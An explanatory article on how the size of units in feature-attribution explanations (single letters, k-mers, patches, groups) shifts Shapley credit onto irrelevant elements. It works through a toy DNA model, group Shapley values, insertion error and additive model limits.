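# Granularity of explanations: how scoring whole motifs can credit irrelevant neighbouring elements

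## What it means to give a whole motif one score

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by dividing the input into parts and giving each part a score, its *attribution*, for how much it contributed to the output. In their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace many of the disagreements between methods to choices that users rarely see. The size of the parts is another such choice.

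An *element* is the smallest part of the input considered, such as a nucleotide (one letter of DNA), an amino acid in a protein, a token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, or a pixel in an image. A *unit* is a set of one or more elements that receives a single score. The *granularity* of an explanation is the size of its units.

Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) note in *MorphoSHAP* that a pixel has a precise location but means little by itself. Image explanations therefore often score square patches or *superpixels*, which are connected regions of similar pixels. Biologists tend to think in *motifs*, short patterns of usually adjacent letters such as the stretch of DNA that a particular protein recognises, so an explanation can treat each motif as one unit. However, a single score for the motif doesn't show which of its letters were responsible for that score.

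### A sequence scored letter by letter

A toy model outputs 1 if the fourth letter of a DNA sequence is G and the fifth is C, and 0 otherwise. Its output for TATGCAAT is 1. To see what the letters contribute, we can replace some of them with a blank that matches nothing and run the model again. Blanking the G or the C drops the output to 0, while blanking any or all of the other six letters leaves it at 1. The G and the C are the *core*, the elements inside a unit on which the output depends. The term is hardly needed when each letter is its own unit, but it becomes useful when the G and the C share a unit with their neighbours.

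That leaves one point of output to divide between two letters, neither of which achieves anything without the other. A standard tool for this is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and dates from 1953. Imagine the players of a game joining one at a time, in some order, with each player getting credit for the change in the payoff at the moment it joins. A player's *Shapley value* is the average of that credit over all possible orders:

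φ(i) = average over all orders of [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S is the set of players who joined before player i, and v(S) is the payoff that S earns without anyone else.

Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, work through a game with three players. Alone they earn 7, 11 and 14. Players 1 and 2 together earn 18, players 1 and 3 earn 21, players 2 and 3 earn 23, and all three earn 25. Player 1 adds 7 in four of the six possible joining orders and 2 in the two orders where it joins last, so its Shapley value is 32/6, or about 5.3. The other two values are about 8.3 and 11.3, and all three add up to 25.

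In an explanation, the players are the units, and the payoff is the model's output when only the units that have joined are visible, minus its output when everything is hidden. In the toy model, the G adds 1 if the C is already there and nothing otherwise. The C comes before the G in half of all orders, so the G gets ½, and by the same reasoning so does the C. The other six letters add nothing in any order and get 0. Sarpong and Commey give the general result that if a payoff requires one whole set of players and nothing else, each member gets an equal share and all other players get zero.

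Those zeros are an instance of the *null-player rule*, also called the dummy rule, which gives exactly zero to a player that never changes the outcome, whichever others have already joined. A single deletion test cannot show that a player is null. If a sequence holds two copies of a pattern and the model needs only one, blanking either copy alone changes nothing, yet neither copy is a null player, because each changes the outcome when it joins before the other. A score of zero does not prove that a player is null either, since a player that helps in some combinations and hurts in others can average out at zero.

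The definition has three further requirements. The values must add up to the total payoff, players with identical effects must get identical values, and when two games are added together, each player's value must be the sum of its values in the two games. As Rozemberczki and colleagues recount, the Shapley value is the only way of dividing a payoff that meets all four requirements.

The scores still depend on what replaces a hidden letter. If the replacement sequence already had a G in the fourth place, the C would get the entire point. Sarpong and Commey find the same shift in credit for a product of two inputs when they change the point of comparison.

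### The same sequence in blocks

The model stays the same, but the units get larger. The table gives the Shapley values for four ways of dividing TATGCAAT into units, and the letters a reader would see highlighted if a display coloured each letter by its unit's score.

| Units | Shapley values | Highlighted letters |
|---|---|---|
| T · A · T · G · C · A · A · T | G ½, C ½, the rest 0 | G, C |
| TA · TG · CA · AT | TG ½, CA ½, the rest 0 | T, G, C, A |
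| TA · TGCA · AT | TGCA 1, the rest 0 | T, G, C, A |
| TATG · CAAT | TATG ½, CAAT ½ | all eight |

Scoring each letter separately shows the reader the two that the model uses. Scoring letters in pairs gives the T the same shade as the G that follows it. When TGCA is scored as one unit, the model appears to have found a four-letter motif, and a reader who knows nothing else about the model cannot tell that it doesn't use two of those letters. Scoring each half of the sequence as one unit highlights every letter, because the cut splits the core and the model needs something from both halves.

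Every number in the table is correct, and the null-player rule holds in every row. But the rule applies only to players, and the T in third place is no longer a player once it shares a unit with the G. The rule can give a score of zero to a whole unit that has no effect, but not to a single letter in a unit that also contains part of the core.

In biology, blocks like these are usually called *k-mers*. A k-mer is a run of k consecutive elements in a biological sequence, so TG is a 2-mer and TGCA is a 4-mer. The k-mers of a sequence overlap unless they are deliberately laid side by side. TATGCAAT contains seven 2-mers, and one of them, GC, coincides with the core, but the division into pairs in the table misses it. Image regions have the same problem. Prabhakaran and colleagues point out that a superpixel may split one visual structure or merge several, while the borders of a regular patch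 follow a grid regardless of what the image contains.

Prabhakaran and colleagues describe the choice of units as a choice of players, which changes the explanation itself. This choice can even move credit between parts that nobody has merged. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, consider a model with two inputs, A and B, and then count an exact copy of B as a third player. If a payoff of 1 requires information from both A and B, each gets ½ when they are the only players. When the copy is included and either version of B can stand in for the other, their formulas give ⅔ to A and only ⅙ to B. The model behaves identically on all real data in both cases.

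### Where the choice of unit enters

In some models the units are built in. You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, define a *self-attributing model* as one whose prediction is a weighted sum of contributions, each computed from one subset of the input:

f(x) = θ₁(x)·h(x_G₁) + θ₂(x)·h(x_G₂) + … + θₘ(x)·h(x_Gₘ)

G₁ to Gₘ are the units, h turns the contents of one unit into a contribution, and the θs are weights. BagNet, which reads an image patch by patch, fits this description. The network for biological data in *FLAN* (Nguyen, Vasilaki and Rodríguez Martínez, 2023) also fits, except that it adds a processing step after the sum.

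The explanation of such a model is its list of terms, so no separate procedure has to estimate them. The weights may depend on the whole input, but h depends only on its own unit. Because h receives each unit whole, the choice of units limits which combinations of elements it can respond to. Changing the units therefore means training another model, which may be more or less accurate. A comparison of explanations from a letter-based and a motif-based model should include the difference in accuracy between the two models.

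A *post-hoc explanation*, by contrast, explains a model that has already been trained, as in the toy example. The analyst picks the units, hides and reveals them, and computes scores without changing the model or its accuracy. Trying another granularity requires only more computation.

Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025) give an example from text in *CafGa*. They asked the language model GPT-4o-mini whether to recommend a restaurant that serves only steak tartare to a customer who will not eat raw meat, and the model correctly advised against it. The two highest-scoring sentences contained the decisive facts, but a developer could not tell from the sentence scores whether the model had taken into account that tartare was the *only* dish. When the developer split the sentences into phrases, the relevant phrases had high scores of their own, which showed that the sentence scores had pointed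 to the right facts. The explanation's fidelity, a measure of how fast the answer changes as high-scoring pieces are added or removed, rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

### Three claims about one score

A score of 1 for the unit TGCA can support a modest claim or a much bolder one, and readers easily confuse the two. The modest claim is that the score is correct for the unit as a whole, meaning that revealing TGCA changes the output by 1 on average. An analyst can check this by hiding and revealing the whole unit. In a self-attributing model, each term's contribution is correct by construction because the prediction is the sum of the terms.

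The claim that every letter in TGCA matters to the model is stronger. To test it, the analyst has to change the T and the A separately, and in combination with other changes, while leaving the rest of the unit in place. In the toy model the claim is false. *Over-crediting* means moving from the correct score to this claim by presenting an element as important because it shares a unit with the core. Very often the claim is implied by the colouring rather than stated in words. Building the units into the model does not prevent over-crediting, since h may have learned to ignore some of the letters it receives.

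A separate claim is that every letter matters to the real task, for instance to whether a protein binds this stretch of DNA. Probing the model cannot establish this, because a model can miss a real cause or rely on a coincidence in its training data.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on health-survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They deliberately left out body mass index, but computed a Shapley value for it in two ways. The first fills in hidden inputs without regard to the visible ones, and gives body mass index zero. The second estimates hidden inputs from the visible ones, and gives body mass index credit because it carries information about waist circumference and the other inputs. This doesn't violate the null-player rule, because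 the second game measures what is informative about the model's output rather than what the model uses, and body mass index is not a null player in that game.

Which version did better depended on the task. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, the version that uses correlations identified more of those genes. On loan data, the version that ignores correlations was better at finding changes that lowered an applicant's predicted risk of default. Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether the explanation is meant to describe the model or the data. Blanking letters, as in the toy example, is a way of describing the model.

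### When a neighbour carries signal

The toy model makes the T and the A in TGCA irrelevant by design. Outside toy examples, we have to test whether a neighbouring letter is irrelevant, because there are many cases among DNA-binding proteins where the obvious guess would be wrong.

Fis, a protein that binds and bends bacterial DNA, recognises a motif of 15 base pairs. In *DNA Sequence Determinants Controlling Affinity, Stability and Shape of DNA Complexes*, researchers swapped individual base pairs just outside that motif in a site that Fis binds strongly. A G in the first position beyond the edge made binding 150 times weaker, and an A made it 10 times weaker. Changes one or two positions further out had no significant effect. An explanation that credited two letters on either side of the motif would therefore be right to include only the nearer one, at least for binding strength.

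That last condition matters because a letter can affect one outcome without affecting another. *Sequences flanking the core-binding site modulate glucocorticoid receptor structure and activity* reports that letters next to the receptor's binding site altered how strongly the receptor activated genes, with no apparent change in how tightly it bound. For NKX2-5, a protein that regulates heart genes, neighbouring letters do affect binding. The measurements in *NKX2-5 congenital heart disease mutations show diverse loss and gain* show a preference for a C before the site CACTT and an A after it, and weaker binding with a T after it. Those flanking letters could help a model predict binding, and if the model used them, an explanation that credited them would be accurate.

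It is less clear how far out such effects reach. In *Nonconsensus flanking sequence of hundreds of base pairs*, Faltejsková, Šulc and Vondrášek (2026) examined 5,000 base pairs on either side of binding sites in living cells and found that the share of G and C letters is usually higher over a wide patch around the site. This statistical pattern in where the sites lie does not show that changing any one of those distant letters would alter binding.

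## How credit reaches irrelevant elements as a unit grows

If we test every letter around a core and find which ones a model ignores, we can calculate how much of a unit's score a reader would wrongly credit to those letters, and how that amount changes as the unit grows. The calculations below use invented units and cores and do not describe any real model.

### One unit around one core

A unit has k elements. Of these, c form the core, and the other k − c have no effect on the output. A reader who sees only the unit's score, and has no reason to favour one member over another, might spread the score evenly and credit each element with 1/k of it. The irrelevant elements then get this share:

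(k − c)/k

For a core of two letters, the share rises quickly at first and then levels off:

| Letters in the unit | Irrelevant letters | Credit for each letter | Share going to irrelevant letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 6 | 4 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| 12 | 10 | 1/12 | 5/6 |

Adding one irrelevant letter to a two-letter core moves a third of the credit to that letter, while growing the unit from eleven letters to twelve moves only another 1/66 of the credit away from the core. The share of credit that irrelevant letters receive depends on the ratio of the unit's length to the core's length. They receive half of the credit in both a four-letter unit with a two-letter core and a twelve-letter unit with a six-letter core.

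The fraction also applies when the score isn't divided among the letters. If a display colours all k letters in the same shade, (k − c)/k of them don't affect the model's output. A biologist who picks a coloured letter at random to mutate has that chance of picking one that has no effect.

In images the share can rise faster, because doubling the side of a square patch quadruples the number of pixels. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, scored patches of 4 × 4 pixels in small images and 16 × 16 pixels in larger ones, noting that removing a single pixel is unlikely to change a prediction meaningfully. If a core exactly filled a 4 × 4 patch, none of the credit would go to irrelevant pixels. A 16 × 16 patch around the same core would contain 240 irrelevant pixels out of 256, or 15/16.

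All of this assumes that the unit contains the whole core. When a boundary splits the core, a larger share of the credit goes to irrelevant elements. In the toy sequence TATGCAAT, the model uses only the G and the C. Dividing the sequence into TATG and CAAT leaves each unit with one core letter and three irrelevant ones, so three quarters of the credit goes to irrelevant letters. The unit TGCA is just as long but contains the whole core, so only half of its credit goes to irrelevant letters.

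### Windows that overlap

The k-mers of a sequence normally overlap, so one core can lie in several units. For example, a self-attributing model might look at every window of k letters, moving one letter at a time. Each window contributes 1 to the prediction if it contains the whole core and 0 otherwise.

Let the core be c adjacent letters starting at position p. A k-letter window contains the whole core if it starts anywhere from p + c − k to p, which gives k − c + 1 windows. Together they cover the 2k − c positions from p + c − k to p + k − 1. Outside the core, 2(k − c) irrelevant positions get some credit. With a two-letter core and six-letter windows, five windows cover ten positions, eight of them irrelevant. A single six-letter unit would have included only four irrelevant letters.

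The credit is not the same at all eight. If we give each letter the total contribution of the windows it lies in, the core letters get 5 each, because they lie in all five windows. A letter d places from the nearest edge of the core lies in k − c + 1 − d of them, as long as d is no more than k − c:

| Distance from the core | Windows containing the letter | Credit relative to a core letter |
|---|---|---|
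| In the core | 5 | 100% |
| 1 | 4 | 80% |
| 2 | 3 | 60% |
| 3 | 2 | 40% |
| 4 | 1 | 20% |
| 5 or more | 0 | 0% |

Across the ten positions, the totals are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. They add up to 30, of which 20 lies outside the core. This two-thirds share is the same as for a single six-letter unit, because four of the six letters in each of the five windows are irrelevant. Overlap therefore doesn't change the share of misplaced credit, but it spreads that credit over twice as many letters and makes it decrease with distance from the core.

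Only the core letters reach the maximum, so a careful reader can find the core exactly by looking for the peak of the slope rather than for everything with a colour. This doesn't work with a single block, because it has no peak.

This only works if there is enough sequence on both sides. TATGCAAT has only three six-letter windows, and all three contain the T before the GC and the A after it, so TGCA looks like a four-letter core. Two cores close together cause a different problem. Suppose there are two two-letter cores with two letters between them, and each six-letter window adds 1 to the score of each of its letters for every core it contains. From the start of one core to the end of the other, the totals are 6, 7, 7, 7, 7 and 6. The two middle letters have no effect, yet they score higher than the outer letter of each core.

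### Why the score stays the same

A unit's Shapley value does not drop or look odd as the unit fills up with irrelevant letters. The proof is in *The Shapley Group Value* (Flores, Molina and Tejada, 2018), which examines what a group of players is worth when it acts as a single player.

They replace the whole group with a single merged player. When that player joins, every member of the group joins at once, and everyone outside the group still joins individually. If v is the payoff in the original game and M is the group, the payoff in the new game is

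v(S) if the merged player is not in S, and v(S ∪ M) if it is.

The *Shapley group value* of M is the ordinary Shapley value of the merged player in this new game.

Adding a null player to the group does not change the group value, as Flores and colleagues prove for every game. The null player never changes the payoff, so the new merged player contributes exactly what the old one did in every situation. The only other difference is that the null player no longer joins on its own, and removing a null player from a game does not change anyone else's Shapley value.

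In the toy model, GC, TGC, TGCA and the whole eight-letter sequence each score 1 as a unit, while the share of irrelevant letters rises from 0 to 1/3, 1/2 and 3/4. More computing time or a better estimate of the Shapley value wouldn't reveal this difference, because the exact value is the same for all four units.

If adding a letter to a unit changes the unit's score, the letter is not a null player. But an unchanged score doesn't prove that the letter is a null player, even in a game where no player ever does harm. For example, the model from Kumar and colleagues needs information from both A and B, and an exact copy of B can stand in for B. The group of A and B has a value of 1, and adding the copy leaves it at 1. Yet the copy has a Shapley value of ⅙ when all three join separately, because it sometimes arrives after A and before B. When A and B always arrive together, the copy can't arrive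 between them, so it adds nothing.

A changed score doesn't prove that the model uses the letter, either. If the method estimates hidden letters from the visible ones, a letter that the model ignores can still receive credit, as body mass index did in the health-survey example.

### Scoring a group or adding up its members

Another way to score a group is to calculate a Shapley value for each member and add them up. The sum measures something different from a score calculated for the group as a unit.

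If the toy model also needs the T in third place, as well as the G and the C, the whole point of output goes to whichever of the three joins last. Each is last in a third of all joining orders, so each gets ⅓, and T and G together get ⅔. If we merge T and G into one player, only the pair and the C matter, and each joins last in half of the orders, so the pair gets ½.

Both numbers are correct. T and G earn ⅔ in total when each can join without the other, and ½ when they always join as a block. Flores and colleagues give the general rule. When a payoff requires all n players, a merged group of m players gets 1/(n − m + 1), while its members' individual values sum to m/n. They compare this to a vote that has to be unanimous, in which every party has the same power no matter how many seats it holds.

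Merging can also raise a group's score. In the game with the copied input, B and its copy get ⅙ each, or ⅓ in total. As a merged player they get ½, because the game now has two players and both are required. Flores and colleagues cite the economist Ilya Segal's result that merging two players raises their joint value if outsiders make them less useful to each other, and lowers it if outsiders make them more useful to each other. T and G are useful together only when C is present, so merging lowers their joint score. B and its copy become interchangeable when A is present, so merging raises theirs.

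Flores and colleagues designed the group value for choosing a whole group, such as when police decide which few members of a terrorist network to neutralise. The people with the highest individual values don't always make the best group, because two of them may duplicate each other. In an explanation, the equivalent choice would be which block of letters to replace as a whole.

The group value merges only one group at a time, but an explanation usually scores every unit. In *groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) instead divide the entire input into non-overlapping groups and treat each group as a player. Lin and colleagues use the same formula for their image patches. This formula does not cover sliding windows, because hiding one window would also hide part of its neighbours. Jullum and colleagues use the term *post-grouped Shapley* for the alternative, which adds up the scores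 of a group's members.

The table compares the three numbers for the unit TG in TATGCAAT, for three versions of the toy model that need different letters.

| Letters the model needs | Sum of members' scores | Shapley group value, all other letters single | groupShapley, all letters in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GC | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| TGC | ⅔ | ½ | ½ |
| TGCA | ½ | ⅓ | ½ |

All three scores agree for a two-letter core. When a model needs every letter of one core, the sum and the Shapley group value agree if the unit contains the whole core or just one letter of it. They differ if the unit contains more than one letter of the core but not all of them. In the bottom row, the Shapley group value treats C and A as separate letters, while groupShapley treats them as one pair. Grouping these two letters, which are outside TG, raises TG's score from ⅓ to ½.

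Jullum and colleagues prove that groupShapley and post-grouped Shapley agree if the model is a sum of functions that each use only one group, and the groups are statistically independent. Independence matters because Jullum and colleagues estimate hidden inputs from visible ones. The two conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and according to the paper, real applications rarely meet them.

In simulated models with ten inputs, arranged either in five pairs or in three larger groups, the gap between the two scores was close to zero when the model was linear and the inputs were independent. It stayed close to zero even when products of inputs from different groups were added. The gap grew as the inputs became more correlated, and it was larger with three groups than with five.

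A non-linear model with interactions between groups already showed a large gap when the inputs were independent. This is puzzling because each interaction involved only two inputs, and the exact scores for such a term should agree when inputs are independent, as they do for a two-letter core. The simulation estimated its averages from 1,000 random samples, so sampling error may account for some of the gap.

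Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer post-grouped Shapley, because its totals are not generally the Shapley values of the game between groups and take much longer to compute. An exact calculation for one player has 2^(M−1) terms when there are M players, so replacing 50 inputs with 5 groups cuts the number of terms by a factor of more than ten trillion. They are right if the question is about whole groups, but checking for over-crediting requires each member's individual credit, which post-grouped Shapley calculates before summing.

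In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) trained neural networks to predict Alzheimer's disease and the stage of breast tumours from gene activity, then added up the approximate Shapley values of the genes in each known biological pathway. They rescaled the totals so that genes belonging to several pathways didn't inflate them. The same total could come from one gene or fifty, so, like any other group score, it doesn't show which genes contributed. They also show the scores of individual genes, however, so readers can see where the credit came from.

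### When the even split is wrong

The calculation of (k − c)/k describes a reader who knows nothing about the inside of a unit. Nothing in the definition of the Shapley value tells anyone to divide a merged player's score evenly, or to divide it at all. (The Owen value, another rule from game theory, does divide a group's score among its members.)

A method with access to the model's weights can sometimes avoid crediting irrelevant elements in a unit. For a function that adds up weighted inputs and then transforms the total, the method that Chen, Lundberg and Lee use divides the score in proportion to what each input added to the total. If G added 3, C added 1 and T added nothing, a score of 1 would be split into ¾ for G, ¼ for C and 0 for T, even though T is in the same unit. These shares only approximate the exact Shapley values.

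The even split can also fail when letters outside the core affect the output. If a neighbour has a weak effect, it should get some credit, so (k − c)/k overstates the error. If one letter in a unit raises the output by 1 and another lowers it by 1, the unit may score 0. An even split then gives both letters no credit, and the reader overlooks two letters that matter.

Readers often attribute a group's score to its most plausible elements instead of splitting it evenly. Jullum and colleagues trained a model on car insurance data to predict whether a customer would make a claim, and scored three groups of inputs: personal information, track record and details of the car. One customer was a single mother who drove 27 miles to work and had four children, two of whom drove. Personal information raised her predicted risk the most, which they call unsurprising given her commute and the two young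 drivers. That explanation may well be right, but the group also included her income, education, job and marital status, and its score would be the same if those had raised the prediction instead. Jullum and colleagues themselves warn that grouping can disguise the contributions of single inputs.

Crediting irrelevant elements is harmless if the reader treats the unit as indivisible. If a biologist plans to replace a six-letter site as a whole, the score of the whole site is the relevant number, and it doesn't matter that four of its letters do nothing. The score is misleading only if she mutates the letters one at a time and expects each to matter.

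Some units have parts that can't sensibly be scored separately. Models often receive a category, such as the type of a car, as a row of zeros with a single 1 marking the right type. Changing a car from a van to a sports car changes two of those numbers, and changing only one would describe a car with no type or with two. Jullum and colleagues suggest scoring the whole row as one group, since people want to know how much the type of car mattered.

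## Why single elements can be too small for an accurate model

Small units limit over-crediting, but units that are too small can make a model inaccurate. Some functions depend on combinations of elements, and no sum of single-element contributions can reproduce them. *Sum-of-Parts* (You et al.) develops this argument for self-attributing models.

### Two letters that only work together

In the toy model, x₁ is 1 when the G is visible and 0 when it is hidden, and x₂ is defined the same way for the C. The output is then x₁·x₂.

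You and colleagues use *insertion error* to measure how well a set of scores accounts for such a function. Starting from a blank input, reveal a set of elements S, and compare the change in the output with the scores of all units that lie completely inside S:

InsErr(S) = | f*(x_S) − f*(0) − sum of αᵢ over all units Gᵢ inside S |

Here f* is the true function, x_S is the input with everything outside S set to zero, and αᵢ is the contribution of unit Gᵢ to the prediction for the full input. The total insertion error is the sum over all possible sets S. For the toy model there are four:

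| Visible letters | Output | Error if G and C score ½ each | Error if both score 0 | Error if GC is one unit scoring 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| G | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| G and C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 1 | 1 | 0 |

No pair of single-letter scores can bring the total error below 1. If G scores a and C scores b, the errors are the absolute values of a, b and 1 − a − b. Since a, b and 1 − a − b add up to 1, their absolute values add up to at least 1.

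No scores have a lower insertion error than the Shapley values of ½ each, but giving both letters zero does equally well. With a three-letter core, zeros still have a total error of 1, while the Shapley values of ⅓ each have a total error of 3. Scores can therefore have a low insertion error without identifying the core.

### What the theorems establish

Giving every element a score of zero works for a product of any length, because the output is 0 until the last element appears. You and colleagues prove that single-element scores need never have a total insertion error above 1 for one product. Their main lower bound, Theorem 2.3, therefore uses two products that share some inputs. With six inputs, the function is

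x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₃x₄x₅x₆

The general construction divides d inputs into three equal-sized blocks. One product uses the first two blocks and the other uses the last two.

Finding the scores with the smallest total error is a linear program, an optimisation problem with a companion problem called its dual. By Theorem 2.3, every permissible solution of the dual gives a lower bound on the error, but the theorem doesn't specify the size of the bound, and one permissible solution gives a bound of zero. To get actual values, You and colleagues ran a solver for up to 20 inputs and fitted a curve that grows roughly as e^(0.198d). They call this exponential growth a conjecture in the paper but state it as part of a theorem in a blog post.

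A short calculation confirms the conjecture for this function when d is a multiple of three. With six inputs, seven subsets have an output above zero, and their outputs add up to 8. Each of these subsets splits into two parts that output 0, as {1, 2, 3, 4} splits into {1, 2, 3} and {4}. The scores of the two parts add up to the score of the whole subset, so the errors on all three sets must add up to at least the subset's output. The seven splits can be chosen so that no part appears twice, so the total error is at least 8. Scores of zero give exactly 8. For larger d, the same argument gives a minimum of 2^(d/3 + 1), which doubles with every three additional inputs.

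The number of subsets grows much faster, because it doubles with each added input. At 18 inputs, the minimum total error is 128 over 262,144 subsets, or about 0.0005 per subset. The average is tiny because the output is zero for almost every subset, so predicting zero is nearly always right.

A measure in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) avoids this problem. It is the share of the output's variance that the best possible sum of single-feature effects leaves unexplained. If each element is visible half the time, the share is 1/3 for a product of two elements, 4/7 for three and about 90% for six. By this measure, single elements do worse as the core gets longer, even though the total insertion error for one product stays at 1.

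You and colleagues also define a *deletion error*, which starts from the full input and removes elements. A unit's score counts as lost as soon as any member is removed. Even for a single product, removing any one input brings the output to 0, so each input would need a score of 1, but the scores must also add up to 1. Their fitted curve gives a minimum total error of about 185,000 for 20 inputs, or 0.18 per subset. The exponential growth of this minimum is also a conjecture in the paper.

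Theorem 2.4 shows that if a function is a polynomial with m terms, a self-attributing model needs at most m groups to reach zero insertion and deletion error. Each group holds the inputs of one term (terms that use the same inputs can share a group), and its score is the value of that term. A product is zero when any of its inputs is zero, and a group's score counts only when all its members are visible, so the two always match. In the six-input example, the groups are {1, 2, 3, 4} and {3, 4, 5, 6}, each with a score of 1.

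This theorem shows that suitable groups exist, but it doesn't provide a way to find them or guarantee that they will be small. For a single product of all inputs, the only group is the entire input. An explanation that gives this group a score of 1 has zero error, but the reader learns very little from it.

The theorems rely on the inputs interacting, meaning that the effect of one depends on another. They don't require the inputs to be statistically correlated, although You et al. describe the underlying problem as one of correlated features.

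### When the limit applies to predictions

You et al. use these results to explain the poor accuracy of earlier self-attributing models. But a model can have insertion error and still predict correctly. Because the weights may depend on the whole input, a model with single-letter units could use x₂ as the weight on x₁ and output x₁·x₂ exactly. For the full input, its scores would be 1 for the G and 0 for the C. These add up to the right prediction but wrongly imply that the G would be enough without the C.

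The limit does apply to predictions if each contribution depends only on its own element. In neural additive models, for example, each input goes through its own small network, and the model adds up the results. In any such model, the predictions for (1,1) and (0,0) have the same total as the predictions for (1,0) and (0,1). If the correct output is x₁·x₂, the first total should be 1 and the second 0. At least one of the four predictions must therefore be wrong by ¼ or more, even with unlimited training data. *Neural Additive Experts* (2026) includes a product in one of its simulated tests for this reason.

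Units with several elements remove the limit, but they make some questions about single elements harder to answer. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies additive models whose terms can use several inputs. On a bike-sharing dataset, test accuracy rose from 0.916 with terms of up to two inputs to 0.918 with three and 0.930 with four. The paper also examines how hard it is to find the smallest set of inputs that guarantees a prediction, no matter how the other inputs vary within a given range. When every term has one input, the number of checks needed grows in proportion to the size of the model. When terms can have several inputs, the worst case takes exponentially many checks under standard assumptions, even if the number per term is capped at a small value. The search becomes manageable again if overlapping terms merge into small blocks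 that share no inputs.

Interactions between elements have been measured well in the Shine–Dalgarno sequence, a short stretch of bacterial messenger RNA that helps the cell start making a protein. *Inference and Visualization of Complex Genotype–Phenotype Maps* reports how much each of nine positions contributes to the efficiency of this process, alone and in combination. Its figures for the separate effects add up to only about 38% of the estimated variance. An earlier version, *Inference and visualization of complex genotype-phenotype maps with gpmap-tools*, finds that pairwise interactions are mostly between positions no more than three apart, while more complex ones reach positions four apart. A unit would have to span up to five letters to capture these interactions.

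### The same measure applied to oversized units

Insertion error can also show when a unit is too large. Suppose we add r letters that the toy model ignores, put them in the same unit as the G and the C, and give that unit a score of 1. The output is 1 in all 2^r subsets where both the G and the C are visible, but the unit's score counts only in the subset where every letter is visible. The total error is therefore 2^r − 1.

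For a fair comparison, the error for single letters must be summed over the same larger number of subsets. Their minimum error of 1 recurs for every combination of visible and hidden letters among the r irrelevant ones, so the minimum total is 2^r.

| Irrelevant letters | Subsets | Least error with single letters | Error with GC as a unit | Error with all letters in one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
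| 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 64 | 16 | 0 | 15 |

Measured by insertion error, scoring a unit with four irrelevant letters is almost as bad as scoring every letter separately. The irrelevant letters affect insertion error, but not the Shapley group value, because insertion error is also computed on subsets that contain only part of the unit.

The penalty for oversized units comes from counting a unit's score only when the whole unit is visible. A trained model doesn't have to follow that rule. It could learn to recognise the G and the C inside a six-letter unit and ignore the other four letters, so its predictions would be correct even with some of those four hidden. Oversized units need not make a function impossible to represent as a sum, as units that are too small can. Larger units can still make learning harder, because the number of possible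 sequences grows from 16 for two letters to 4,096 for six and almost 17 million for twelve.

### Blocks that miss the core

A unit also has to be in the right place. Suppose a model divides a sequence into non-overlapping blocks of k letters, starting at a random offset. A core of c adjacent letters has c − 1 gaps between its letters, and each gap has a 1/k chance of being a block boundary. If the core is no longer than a block, at most one boundary can fall inside it, so the chance that the core is split is

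(c − 1)/k

For a two-letter core, the table lists this chance and the share of a block's credit that goes to irrelevant letters, which is (k − 2)/k when the core is intact. The last column averages this share over intact and split cores, assuming that both halves of a split core get equal credit and that credit is spread evenly within each block.

| Letters per block | Chance of splitting the core | Irrelevant share if intact | Average irrelevant share |
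|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 4/9 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 25/36 |
| 12 | 1/12 | 5/6 | 121/144 |

Blocks of two letters split a two-letter core half the time. When they do, neither block contains both the G and the C, so an additive model has the same limitation it had with single letters. Longer blocks split the core less often but include more letters that have no effect.

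Blocks can split a core even when its length is known and they are made to match it. Six-letter blocks split a six-letter core five times out of six, because only one of the six possible offsets lines up with it. In images, a boundary can cut the core horizontally or vertically, and a grid of 16 × 16 patches at a random offset splits a 4 × 4 core about 34% of the time. If overlapping windows are at least as long as the core and move one letter at a time, one of them always contains the whole core. However, they spread the credit over more letters.

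### A non-linear step after the sum

These limits apply to models whose prediction is a plain sum. The FLAN network can avoid them. As Nguyen, Vasilaki and Rodríguez Martínez (2021), in *It's FLAN time! Summing feature-wise latent representations for interpretability*, describe it, the network turns each element into a vector, adds up the vectors, and passes the total to a second network, ψ:

f(x) = ψ( φ₁(x₁) + φ₂(x₂) + … + φ_N(x_N) )

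The toy model fits this form with single letters as units. If φ gives 1 to a G in fourth place, 1 to a C in fifth place and 0 to everything else, and ψ outputs 1 only when the total is 2, the prediction is correct for every sequence. Nguyen and colleagues cite the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, under which any continuous function of several inputs can be built from functions of one input and addition. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about how far the theorem applies to neural networks.

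The drawback is that a letter's number before the final step no longer equals its effect on the output. The G always adds 1 to the total, but this changes the output only if the C is there. Nguyen and colleagues suggest estimating an element's effect by passing its vector alone through ψ. In the toy model, this gives 0 for both the G and the C, although together they produce the entire output. They note that such effects don't generally add up, and that the estimate improves as ψ gets closer to linear. But a fully linear ψ would turn the model back into a plain sum, which can't represent the interaction.

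Nguyen and colleagues also measure each element's importance by the length of its vector. This picks out the G and the C in the toy model, but it isn't reliable in general. Suppose φ gives 5 to the third letter, whatever it is, and ψ first subtracts 5 from the total. The predictions don't change, but the third letter now seems to be the most important in the sequence.

If the vectors are long enough, each element can have its own position in the total. The total is then a copy of the whole input, and ψ can be any ordinary neural network. Processing the elements separately therefore no longer restricts the model, and the hard part of explaining the model becomes explaining ψ.

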